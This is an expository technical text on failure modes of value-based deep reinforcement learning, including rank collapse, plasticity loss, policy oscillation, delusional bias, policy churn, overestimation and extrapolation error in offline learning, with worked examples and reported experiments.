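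$$\sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\phi(s'_i,a'_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i\|\phi(s_i,a_i)\|^2.$$

This is the earlier condition for divergence, $\gamma k(B,A) > k(A,A)$, summed over the data. In another test, DQN and CQL continued training from a checkpoint that played well and had low alignment. Performance dropped immediately and alignment rose, although the training loss stayed small.

The proposed regulariser, DR3, adds a multiple of $\sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\phi(s'_i,a'_i)$ to the loss. The table gives normalised scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over a long training run. REM trains on random mixtures of several Q-functions.

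| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% collected | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

Kumar and colleagues found that DR3 also reduced rank collapse, although it does not directly optimise for high rank. DR3 raised CQL's median score by 31.5 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for the singular-value penalty. With long training, the performance of agents with DR3 still declined from its peak, but less than that of agents without it.

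### How update rank and feature rank can disagree

A network's update rank can rise while its feature rank falls, because update rank covers changes in every layer and feature rank describes only the outputs of the last hidden layer. Suppose the features of every state are multiples of one vector, so the feature rank is 1. Training only the last layer would then change the values of all states in fixed proportions. But the earlier layers determine each state's multiple, and if training can adjust these multiples separately, the update rank can be high.

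The effective rank of the features can also be high while the update rank is low. For example, a feature matrix for four states with singular values 10, 3, 3 and 3 has an effective rank of 4, because the first three values make up only 84 per cent of the sum. If plain gradient descent trains only the last layer, and the TD error is the same at each state, the update matrix is proportional to $\Phi\Phi^\top$. Its singular values are then proportional to the squares, 100, 9, 9 and 9. Only the largest passes the threshold of a tenth, so the update rank is 1.

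The update rank rose within the first few million frames in agents that kept collecting new data, whereas features collapsed most clearly after long training on a fixed dataset or with many gradient steps per new transition. The update rank also doesn't capture alignment between a state and an action missing from the data, because Lyle and colleagues measured the rank on states from the replay buffer.

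### Whether feature rank predicts performance

Low feature rank often accompanied poor play in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link over a much wider range of settings in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. With one algorithm, a small batch size and a few learning rates, agents with a higher effective rank scored better on Atari. When they added other models and a broader range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features matched the best scores from the narrow comparison, and some with a high rank played badly.

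The activation function explains part of the difference. Across 256 configurations on *Asterix* and *Gravitar*, rank and performance were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units but not in those with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final effective rank by about 67 on average, without a matching gain in performance. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute both the late collapse and the accompanying poor scores to large numbers of dead ReLU units, which are stuck at zero for every input.

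They also describe three phases in the training of an offline DQN agent with ReLU units. The effective rank first drops within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. It then rises as the agent learns to earn high returns. In some runs it later collapses, often together with performance. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has barely started learning or that it has trained too long. Agents with a very low learning rate stayed in the first phase, while those with a high one soon reached the last. The effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing the architecture, the learning rate and the stage of training.

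### Loss of plasticity

Testing whether a network can still learn is more direct than measuring the rank of its features. *Loss of plasticity*, or capacity loss, means that a network becomes worse at fitting new targets after training on old ones. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* tests for this using target-fitting capacity, the measure introduced earlier. Lyle also examined capacity loss outside reinforcement learning, on a sequence of prediction tasks with handwritten digits. The loss was greatest in small networks with ReLU units. To reduce it, Lyle proposes a regulariser on the features.

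Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem that they call the *primacy bias*. An agent's dataset starts small and grows, so the agent may overfit its first experiences and then fail to make use of later ones. To counter this, they reset part of the agent's network to new random weights at regular intervals but keep its replay buffer, so the new weights learn from early and late experience together. These resets consistently improved performance on Atari games with little data and on simulated-robot tasks.

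A reset can remove the effects of early targets on the weights, but not errors passed on through the targets. This may be why training new networks did not prevent rank collapse in Kumar and colleagues' grid world. Lyle and colleagues use a similar remedy after training ends, by training a fresh network to imitate the finished agent.

Many measurements correlate with plasticity loss, but its causes are still unclear (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory of how plasticity loss results from starting each round of training with the weights from the end of the last one. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues studied PPO with continuous actions, where the policy adds random variation around a preferred action. The size of this variation significantly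 affected how much plasticity the agent lost, which suggests that the actor's exploration matters as well as the critic's targets.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) distinguishes feature collapse from value divergence in soft actor-critic at high update-to-data ratios. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, about three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but its values did not diverge. On two other robots, Walker2d and Ant, the two problems appeared together at 8 and 16 updates per step. On Hopper at 16 updates per step, one run triggered a divergence warning, although the setting did not count as collapsed.

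Such labels can depend on the exact threshold. That study counts a critic as collapsed only if more than half its units are dormant, and Ant's share of dormant units was between 50.7 and 51.7 per cent. With a threshold of 55 per cent, Ant at 2 and 4 updates per step would not have counted as collapsed.

### Learning useful features from imperfect targets

A network can also learn useful features from bootstrapped targets before those targets are accurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* for a family of problems they constructed for the purpose.

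Each episode has $H$ stages, and the observation at each stage is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Rewards and transitions depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observation. The current observation and action shift the distribution of the next observation only slightly from uniform over the sphere. The agent has a separate critic for each stage, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It explores by choosing actions at random. For each update, it collects new episodes, takes one gradient step and then copies the weights to the target network.

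If the first useful target for a stage contains a quadratic pattern strong enough to stand out from the sampling noise, and the network is wide enough, one update makes the network's hidden features correlate better with that pattern. Li and colleagues compare this update with one that uses the same data and targets but changes only the output layer. Apart from sampling error, training all the layers makes the response to the quadratic pattern $2(d+1)$ times as large, or 22 times for $d = 10$. With enough data, it also gives a strictly lower prediction error.

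A narrower version of the problem shows how an inaccurate critic can teach the stage before it. There are two actions, $a = +1$ and $a = -1$, and the agent receives a reward only at the last stage. The optimal values at the last stage have the form

$$Q(x,a) = c + a\beta\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is a quadratic function with an average of zero. Suppose the critic has found $g$ but its estimate of $\beta$ is positive and far too small. The greedy target for the stage before is then $c + \beta|g(x)|$. Because $g$ has a long positive tail, $|g|$ is still positively correlated with $g$. The current observation and action slightly change how likely large values of $g$ are at the next stage, so the target contains the quadratic pattern that the earlier critic needs, though at the wrong size. As the last critic improves, it corrects the size of that pattern too.

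Li and colleagues prove that the error at all stages falls at least as fast as $e^{-cK/(Hd)}$ after $K$ updates, for some constant $c > 0$. The error excludes any offset shared by both actions, which doesn't affect the greedy choice. Errors from limited data and finite width add to the bound and accumulate with more updates, so training longer eventually stops helping.

The construction also makes early decisions unimportant. With the smallest dimensions the theorem allows, the difference in value between the two actions shrinks at least 96-fold with each stage further from the reward. The error bound is the same for all stages, so it may exceed these differences and doesn't guarantee that the critic ranks early actions correctly, though choosing the wrong one loses little return. The proof also relies on smooth quadratic targets, fresh data for every update and exploration that tries both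 actions equally often. By contrast, agents that lost plasticity or aligned their features usually trained many times on the same data, often with targets from actions that the data did not contain.

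## From approximate values to a policy

A greedy policy depends only on how the actions rank by estimated value, so a network with very inaccurate values can still produce an optimal policy. A network that evaluates the agent's current policy perfectly can also lead the agent to a worse policy.

### When a bad fit still gives the right choice

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, start with a *bandit*, a problem with a single state in which each action brings a reward and nothing follows. Their example has two actions with true rewards of 20 and 3. The approximator has one weight $w$ and estimates the rewards as $3w$ and $w$, so it can't match both. If a share $p$ of the data comes from the first action, the least-squares fit is

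$$w = \frac{9p}{9p + (1-p)}\cdot\frac{20}{3} + \frac{1-p}{9p+(1-p)}\cdot 3.$$

This is a weighted average of 6.67, which fits the first action exactly, and 3, which fits the second. Whatever the data, $w$ is positive, so $3w$ is larger than $w$ and the greedy choice is right.

In that example, the best possible $w$ is wrong by 2.75 at each action, which is small compared with the gap of 17 between the rewards. If the true rewards are instead 20 and 18, the smallest possible worst-case error rises to 8.5 and the gap shrinks to 2. With equal data from both actions, $w$ is 7.8 and the estimates are 23.4 and 7.8. The second estimate is less than half the true reward, but the agent still picks the better action. Earlier guarantees for misspecified bandits don't cover this case because they required the worst-case error to be small relative to the gap.

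The features happen to favour the first action. If the true rewards are 18 and 20, $w$ lies between 6 and 20, and the agent picks the first action, which is worse, however much data it has.

Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact condition for the favourable case. Suppose the model has $d$ weights and there are more than $d$ actions. For each set of $d$ actions with linearly independent features, there is one choice of weights that fits their rewards exactly. If all these solutions rank the best action first, so does every least-squares fit, regardless of how often each action occurs in the data. This is because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of the exact solutions, and averaging solutions that all rank the same action first keeps that action first. If any of the exact solutions ranks another action first, some mixture of data leads to the wrong choice.

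When the condition holds by a small margin, standard algorithms do well without modification. An epsilon-greedy agent that explores with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$ loses total reward on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so its average loss per round goes to zero. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the misfit.

A nonlinear model can identify the better action even when its value estimates are far off. Suppose a model's estimates for two actions always differ by exactly 0.2, but training can change their average and which one is higher. With true rewards of 20 and 3 and equal data for each action, the model learns estimates of 11.6 and 11.4. Both are wrong by more than 8, but the better action still has the higher estimate. This holds for any two unequal rewards, as long as the data include both actions.

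Banerjee and Gopalan extend the idea to tasks with several steps, using fitted Q-learning on data from a fixed policy. This method fits the last step first and works backwards. They require that whenever the weights for the next step rank the best action first in every state, the fit for the current step does so too. If this still holds under small changes in the mix of data, the greedy policy is optimal with high probability given enough data. The approximator needn't be able to represent the optimal Q-function or the targets.

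An agent can't check the condition without knowing the true values, so the condition is more useful for explaining why a poor fit worked than for predicting whether one will. The result for tasks with several steps assumes that the agent's choices don't affect its data.

### A policy that decides where its values are accurate

Suppose the true rewards in the bandit are 2 and −3, with the same features. The fitted weight is now positive only if more than a third of the data comes from the first action. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ that currently prefers the first action takes it 95 per cent of the time. In the long run this gives $w \approx 0.65$, so the agent keeps preferring the first action. An agent that prefers the second action takes the first only 5 per cent of the time, which gives $w \approx -1.8$ and estimates of −5.5 and −1.8. It therefore keeps preferring the second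 action, even though the first has the higher reward.

In longer tasks, the policy determines which states the agent visits, and training makes the values accurate in those states. But to improve the policy, the agent has to compare these values with the values of states it rarely visits. Young and Sutton isolate this problem in three small examples.

Each episode starts in state A, where the agent makes its only choice. Going left leads through B and D to the end, and going right leads through C and E. The three examples differ only in the rewards along these paths, which always add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right, without discounting. B and E share one weight and C and D share another, so the two states in each pair always have the same estimate. The agent repeatedly fits the values to the full returns of its current policy, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it,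 and then switches to the greedy policy.

| Example | True values of B and D | True values of C and E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches policy every time |
| Two end points | 0 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its current policy |
| Worst case | 0 and −1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

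In the oscillating example, an agent that goes left learns the correct values of B and D. Because C shares a weight with D, the estimate for C becomes 1, and right looks better than left. The agent then goes right and learns the correct values of C and E. The estimate for B rises to 3 along with the estimate for E, and left looks better again.

In the example with two end points, each policy looks better under its own evaluation. If the agent starts with a random policy that goes right with probability $\rho$, the estimates are $-\rho$ for B and $3\rho - 1$ for C. The agent therefore ends up going right if $\rho$ is above ¼ and left otherwise.

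In the worst-case example, the estimates are $3\rho$ for B and $3\rho - 1$ for C. Left looks better by 1 whatever the agent has been doing, so the agent always ends up with the worse policy.

In each of these examples, the approximator can represent the better policy, which only requires a higher weight for C than for B. It can also evaluate either policy without error in the states that policy visits, so it isn't obviously inadequate. In the worst-case example, the agent abandons the better policy because it evaluates that policy perfectly. Bootstrapping isn't the cause, because the targets are complete returns. Young and Sutton prove that a bootstrapped version of the procedure has the same end points in these examples.

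### What learning algorithms do on these examples

Ordinary algorithms change their values and policies gradually, which might let the two adjust to each other. Young and Sutton tested this with Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, one with a Monte Carlo critic and one with a TD critic. They ran each algorithm 30 times on each example.

In the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently converged to the worse policy. Q-learning at first tended towards the better one, then dropped suddenly to the worse one as its values became more accurate. In the example with two end points, each algorithm reached one policy in some runs and the other policy in others, and some runs with the TD critic seemed to reach neither. In the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right for which the two actions had about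 equal estimated values. With the Monte Carlo fit, the estimates are equal when the agent goes right half the time, which earns 1 on average instead of 2.

Young and Sutton then removed the explicit weight sharing and trained DQN on a one-dimensional input. They arranged the states along a line so that a network with two hidden units would have a similar trade-off. Such a network can divide the line into about three flat stretches, which is enough to evaluate either path exactly, but only by giving B and E the same value or C and D the same value. A network with four hidden units is large enough to avoid the trade-off.

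With four units, DQN learned good policies in all the examples, though very slowly in the worst case. With two units, 23 of 30 runs in the worst-case example ended with values that favoured the worse policy. The other seven ended with nearly equal values and kept switching between policies. In the oscillating example, the agent also kept switching and earned less reward. In the example with two end points, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all of them eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton don't know whether this escape is typical of DQN or specific to their set-up.

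The experiments show that the mechanism doesn't require explicitly shared weights, but these networks are too small to show that it is common. The slow progress with four units suggests that extra capacity may remove the bad end point, but that its effect on training may take longer to disappear.

### Three DQN runs from the same start

In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) show that an agent can lose a good policy even when its approximator can represent the optimal Q-function. In an environment with two states and two actions, they used a linear approximator with two features, one of which was the optimal Q-function. They ran DQN with a replay buffer and a target network three times from the same initial weights, at which the greedy policy was already optimal.

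One run converged to the optimal Q-function. Another converged to a worse policy, and the last kept switching between two suboptimal policies. The runs differed only in their random samples.

Gopalan and Thoppe explain this by dividing the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the policy is constant, so the distribution of the data is too. The average update is then a linear function of the weights and moves them towards a single point, the TD fixed point for that region. If this point lies inside its own region, the weights can settle there. If it lies in another region, the weights cross the boundary, the policy changes, and the average update changes abruptly.

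Oscillation occurs when the updates on both sides of a boundary push the weights across it. In Young and Sutton's oscillating example, write $b$ for the weight that B and E share and $c$ for the one that C and D share. With small steps, the average changes in $(b, c)$ are proportional to

$$(3-b,\; 2-c) \text{ when right is greedy}, \qquad (0-b,\; 1-c) \text{ when left is greedy}.$$

At $b = c = 1.5$, these are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$. When right is greedy, $b$ rises faster than $c$ until left looks better. When left is greedy, $b$ falls faster than $c$ until right looks better again. The weights therefore stay near the line $b = c$ and slide along it until the two pushes cancel at $b = c = 1.5$. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a point a *sliding mode* attractor. With shrinking step sizes, the weights converge while the greedy policy keeps switching, so stable value estimates don't prove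 that the policy has settled.

In the three-run example, the analysis finds two fixed points inside their own regions, one optimal and one not, and a sliding-mode point between two other policies. The average pushes can also cancel at one more point, but it is unstable, and noise drives the weights away from it. In another two-state example, the weights end at the same point wherever they start, and that point belongs to the worst of the four possible policies.

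The theorem behind this applies to Q-learning and SARSA, a variant whose targets use the action the current policy takes next. It assumes a linear approximator, shrinking step sizes, and fresh samples from the current policy instead of a replay buffer. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which Q-learning does not always guarantee. When the Q-function is stored as a table, the same analysis gives the known result that learning converges to the optimal Q-function.

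### How the exploration rate adds and removes end points

More exploration gives neglected states and actions more weight in the fit, but it can also have unexpected effects. Lim and Lee show this with two examples, each with one state, two actions and one weight. In the first, the agent uses an epsilon-greedy policy both to act and to compute targets, and for some values of $\epsilon$ the projected Bellman equation has no solution. This happens if the fixed point for the policy favouring each action gives the other action a higher value.

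The other example is the one mentioned earlier, in which a larger $\epsilon$ creates an optimal solution that Q-learning can't reach. The two actions have rewards of −0.1 and −0.78, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Always taking the first action is best, with a return of −10 compared with −78. Suppose the estimates for the two actions are $w$ and $0.1w$. The agent takes the greedy action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the other with probability $\epsilon$, and its targets use the highest estimate. While the first action is greedy, the average update to $w$ is proportional to

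$$-(0.1 - 0.022\epsilon) + (0.099\epsilon - 0.01)\,w.$$

The first action is greedy only if $w$ is positive. If $\epsilon$ is below about 0.101, this expression is negative for every positive $w$, so $w$ falls until the second action looks better. Above that threshold, the update is zero at some positive $w$, which is about 9.8 when $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example. The greedy choice is then optimal, although the network predicts a positive return even though every reward is negative.

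The solution is also unstable. Because $w$ now has a positive coefficient, a slightly larger $w$ makes the update positive and a slightly smaller one makes it negative, so any deviation grows. The stable solution at $\epsilon = 0.2$ is $w \approx -0.46$, where the agent prefers the second action.

Gathering the data with a fixed policy avoids the abrupt changes in the distribution of states. Training can still converge to a bad solution, because the maximum in the Q-learning target still changes with the weights. Lim and Lee give an example with fixed data and two solutions, only one of which is optimal. Q-learning converges to the suboptimal solution if training starts close to it.

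### Delusional bias

Q-learning can also base a value on a combination of action choices even when its approximator cannot represent a greedy policy that makes all of them. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error *delusional bias*.

In a small example of the problem, an agent starts by choosing whether to stop for a reward of 0.6 or continue to state X. At X, action $a$ leads to state Y with no reward, and action $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 0.4. At Y, action $a$ ends the episode with a reward of 0, and action $b$ ends it with a reward of 1. Suppose X and Y have identical features, so a greedy policy has to choose the same action in both. Suppose also that the agent stores its values in a table, which isolates the effect of this restriction.

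Choosing the best action separately in each state gives both X and Y a value of 1, through $a$ at X and $b$ at Y. Continuing therefore seems worth 1, but no policy available to the agent takes $a$ at X and $b$ at Y. If it takes $a$ in both states it earns 0, and if it takes $b$ in both it earns 0.4. Stopping would have been better, since it earns 0.6. All the outcomes here are certain, so this error differs from the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy values.

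Lu and colleagues propose storing each value together with the choices it depends on. They call these records *information sets*. In the example, the value of 1 at Y is stored with the condition that the agent takes $b$ in both states. Under that condition, X is worth 0.4. Another record, for taking $a$ in both states, gives X a value of 0. Both values are below 0.6, so the agent stops. Lu and colleagues prove that their algorithms remove delusional bias and find the best policy the approximator can express, and that the number of records grows only polynomially.

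That guarantee doesn't carry over easily to deep networks. The algorithms store values in a table, and they must repeatedly check whether some setting of the weights could produce a given set of choices. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) note in *ConQUR* that this check is manageable for linear models but impractical for networks. The exponent in their version of the bound on the number of records also grows with the number of weights, so the bound is of little use for a network with a million weights.

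ConQUR replaces the strict check with a penalty. If the target for a transition used action $\sigma(s')$ at the next state, the loss gains the term

$$\lambda \sum_{a'} \big[\,Q(s',a') - Q(s',\sigma(s'))\,\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero as long as the action behind the target still has the highest estimate. The full method also trains several Q-functions in parallel, each with its own record of earlier choices, and continues with the most promising.

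Su and colleagues first added only the penalty to DQN and Double DQN on 19 Atari games. With the best of five values of $\lambda$ for each game, the penalty improved DQN on 16 games and Double DQN on 17. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, it improved each on 11. The second comparison is fairer, because picking the best of five settings after seeing the results favours the new method.

They then tested the full method on 59 games by retraining the last layer of finished DQN agents. Scores rose by 189 per cent on average, though a handful of very large gains, such as a 35-fold increase on *Venture*, account for much of that figure. They also compared ConQUR with a more demanding baseline, in which the same number of Q-functions were retrained in the same way but without the penalty. ConQUR scored at least 10 per cent higher on 16 games, 1 to 10 per cent higher on 19, about the same on 16 and lower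 on 8.

The remedy therefore helps, but usually not by much. Su and colleagues take the gains as strong evidence that ordinary DQN suffers from delusional bias. However, the penalty also discourages the greedy action from changing between updates. That action changes remarkably often in deep Q-learning, so this second effect could also explain some of the gains.

### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single gradient update changes the greedy action. They compared the network with a copy from one update earlier, using states from the replay buffer. For Double DQN on 15 Atari games, the greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states per update. For R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, the figure was about 6 per cent. They call this rapid change *policy churn*.

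If each update changes the greedy action in roughly 10 per cent of states, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times per state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. By comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about 10 times during training.

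Most of these changes can't be improvements, since they continue at around 5 per cent per update on *Pong* after the agent has stopped getting better. They do little damage there because many states allow more than one adequate action. For example, a paddle can often move either way and still reach the ball in time. But the actions that swap places are mostly not exact duplicates, and giving the agents more redundant actions had little effect on churn.

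To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training. Churn persisted when they held the data distribution fixed and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they froze the earlier layers, which left only a linear model to train. Advantage learning, an older method that lowers the values of actions other than the best, also reduced churn substantially. Part of the churn therefore occurs because the values of actions are so close that a small change in the network can reorder them.

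Networks with more layers or wider layers churned more. The proposed explanation is that each update affects the values of all states and actions, and that the updates are noisy because they come from small batches. Schaul and colleagues didn't directly measure the influence between states. The kernel measurements by Achiam and colleagues could explain the effect of depth, but not the effect of width.

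Churn also affects exploration. An agent that always takes the greedy action still tries different actions if the greedy action keeps changing. Schaul and colleagues tested this with four versions of Double DQN. The standard version explored with $\epsilon = 0.01$. A second set $\epsilon$ to zero after a short initial phase and did about as well in many games. A third kept $\epsilon = 0.01$ but chose its actions with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its score. The fourth removed both sources of exploration, and its performance collapsed in most games.

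Churn can replace random exploration, but agents have far more of it than they need. Acting with a copy of the network that changed only about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. Agents with advantage learning also trained successfully with $\epsilon = 0$, despite their lower churn. Schaul and colleagues suggest developing a separate exploration mechanism with similar benefits, so that designers could make learning steadier without accidentally reducing exploration.

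### Whether policy gradients escape

A Monte Carlo policy-gradient method avoids the failures in Young and Sutton's examples because it doesn't compare estimated values. If the agent goes right with probability $\rho$, its expected return is $2\rho$ in every example. Following the gradient therefore always makes going right more likely, even in the worst-case example, where the fitted value of going left is higher by 1. More generally, the method follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return. The best policy it can represent maximises that return, so with suitably shrinking steps the method has no systematic tendency to move away from that policy. It may still stop at a local maximum with a lower return, and its updates have high variance.

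Actor-critic methods reduce the variance, but whether they keep this protection depends on how they use the critic. The actor's update is proportional to $G - V_w(s)$. If $G$ is the complete observed return, the critic affects the update only through $V_w(s)$, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. Since the action probabilities sum to 1, this term's contribution averages to zero, and even a badly wrong critic doesn't change the expected direction of the update. If $G$ ends in a bootstrapped estimate, the critic's error at a later state can depend on the action and no longer cancels. The actors in Young and Sutton's experiments relied on the critic's values one step ahead, which is why they failed along with Q-learning.

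Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *PC-PG* that policy gradients avoid delusional bias but can explore poorly, because they make only local improvements. If the agent always starts in the same place and a reward requires one exact sequence of actions, it may get no useful gradient until it finds that sequence by chance. The number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. With two actions to choose from at each step, a 20-step task has over a million possible sequences. Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration has the same problem.

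PC-PG keeps a collection of earlier policies and uses them to start training from a wide range of states. When the approximator groups states together, PC-PG's guarantee depends on how different the grouped states are in the places an optimal policy visits, and poor groupings elsewhere don't affect it. The bound multiplies this difference by a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, or 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The guarantee would give little protection in Young and Sutton's worst-case example, where the better path runs through states grouped with very different ones.

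### Evidence from larger networks

The clearest cases of oscillation and convergence to a bad policy come from approximators with a few weights. Gopalan and Thoppe expect more complicated approximators to be unreliable too, unless the problem has some favourable structure. The experiments with larger networks give only indirect evidence on this.

Schaul and colleagues think high churn is unlikely to be a larger-scale version of the oscillation in Young and Sutton's examples. That kind of oscillation comes from having too little capacity to evaluate both policies at once, so it should become rarer as networks grow, whereas churn increases. Churn also persisted when the data came from a fixed policy and the targets were observed returns, which removes the feedback between values and policy. We therefore can't infer much from churn about how often agents get trapped.

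ConQUR's results are more direct evidence because they come from full-sized Atari agents. But Su and colleagues froze the features and retrained only the last layer, which gives the approximator much less freedom than training the whole network. Their scores also don't show how far the original agents were from the best policy their networks could represent. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an agent settled on a bad policy or just learned slowly or explored poorly. Repeating Gopalan and Thoppe's test on a large network, with many runs from a single good policy, would at least show how often training moves away from that policy.

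## Values for actions and states missing from the data

A greedy policy may choose an action that never occurs in the data. The value estimate for such an action depends only on the network's initial weights and on how updates for other actions change it.

Suppose a walking robot can push off with a force between 0 and 1, but the data contain only forces up to 0.5. Over that range, the value rises linearly from 0 to 5. A network that continues the line predicts 10 for a force of 1, even if the robot would fall over. The greedy policy then picks a force of 1, which is as far from the data as possible. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies this linear extrapolation as a key source of error. ReLU networks are prone to it because their output is piecewise linear and eventually follows a straight line in any direction away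 from the data.

### Overestimation from the maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that taking a maximum over estimated action values can give an overestimate on average, even when the errors in the estimates average zero. Suppose the next state has $n$ actions with the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The Q-learning target is then too high by $\gamma \max_i Y_i$.

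To find the average, write each error as $Y_i = 2\varepsilon u_i - \varepsilon$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1. The largest $u_i$ is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma \max_i Y_i\right] = \gamma\int_0^1 (2\varepsilon u - \varepsilon)\,n u^{n-1}\,du = \gamma\varepsilon\left(\frac{2n}{n+1} - 1\right) = \gamma\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

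With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is too high by an average of $0.81\varepsilon$ for ten actions and $0.33\varepsilon$ for two. Bootstrapping passes this overestimate to earlier states, where taking another maximum adds to it. If every state has ten equally good actions and each update has new errors, the overestimate approaches $0.81\varepsilon/(1-0.99) = 81\varepsilon$.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal values. If the best action's value exceeds every other by more than $2\varepsilon$, the errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

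They also worked out how accurate the approximator must be on a path to a goal with a reward of 1. A low discount factor makes values far from the goal almost zero, and a high one makes neighbouring values nearly equal, so a small bias can reverse their order. With ten actions and a path of 100 steps, they expect Q-learning to fail if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.0046, whatever the discount factor. This threshold assumes the full bias at the first step and correct values after it. In their simulated robot task, no true value could exceed 1, but one type of network often overshot its targets by 10 or more.

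Errors in action values needn't be random or independent to make the maximum too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered $m$ actions with equal true values, whose estimates have errors that average zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is $C$, the maximum estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. They also fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but was less accurate between them, so the maximum across actions was further above the true value. Extra capacity therefore doesn't remove this bias when data are sparse.

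### What double estimators correct

Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one estimator and values it with another. This avoids overestimation if the second estimator's errors average zero and are independent of the first's.

Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first estimator picks the wrong one a fifth of the time. The average target is then 0.8 before discounting, below the true maximum of 1. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) links this underestimation to non-optimal fixed points.

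Double DQN uses the target network as its second estimator. On Atari, it brought the estimated values much closer to the returns the agents earned, and scores improved on several games. But the target network's weights are copied from the network that chooses the action, so the two networks' errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN's correction of overestimation as partial.

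Missing data make the problem harder, because networks trained on the same data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested the common precaution of training several critics and using the lowest estimate. They used between 2 and 20 critics on three fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The lowest estimates were still too high, by about 2,500 to 26 trillion.

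### How one unseen action inflates other values

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the unrealistic values of unseen state-action pairs *extrapolation error*. This error can spread through a chain of states, as in the following example. Action $a$ moves one step along the chain and earns a reward of 1 at the end. Action $b$ ends the episode with no reward. The dataset contains only $a$, and the network happens to estimate the value of $b$ at 1.5 times that of $a$ in every state.

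In the last state, training correctly sets the value of $a$ to 1, and the network extrapolates 1.5 for $b$. Q-learning uses the higher value to compute the target for the previous state, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ that target is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ instead of 0.9. This raises the estimate for $b$ in that state too, and the error grows with every step back.

| Steps to the reward | True value of $a$ | Estimate for $a$ | Estimate for $b$ |
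|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.82 | 2.73 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 20.1 | 30.2 |

The TD error is zero on every transition in the dataset, so the training loss does not show that the value of $b$ is too high. The greedy policy takes $b$ and receives no reward. An agent that gathered its own data would try $b$, receive no reward and lower the estimate, but an agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot make this correction.

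Fujimoto and colleagues name two further causes. The data may be distributed differently from the states and actions the new policy visits, and it may contain too few samples of a transition with random outcomes to estimate their probabilities accurately.

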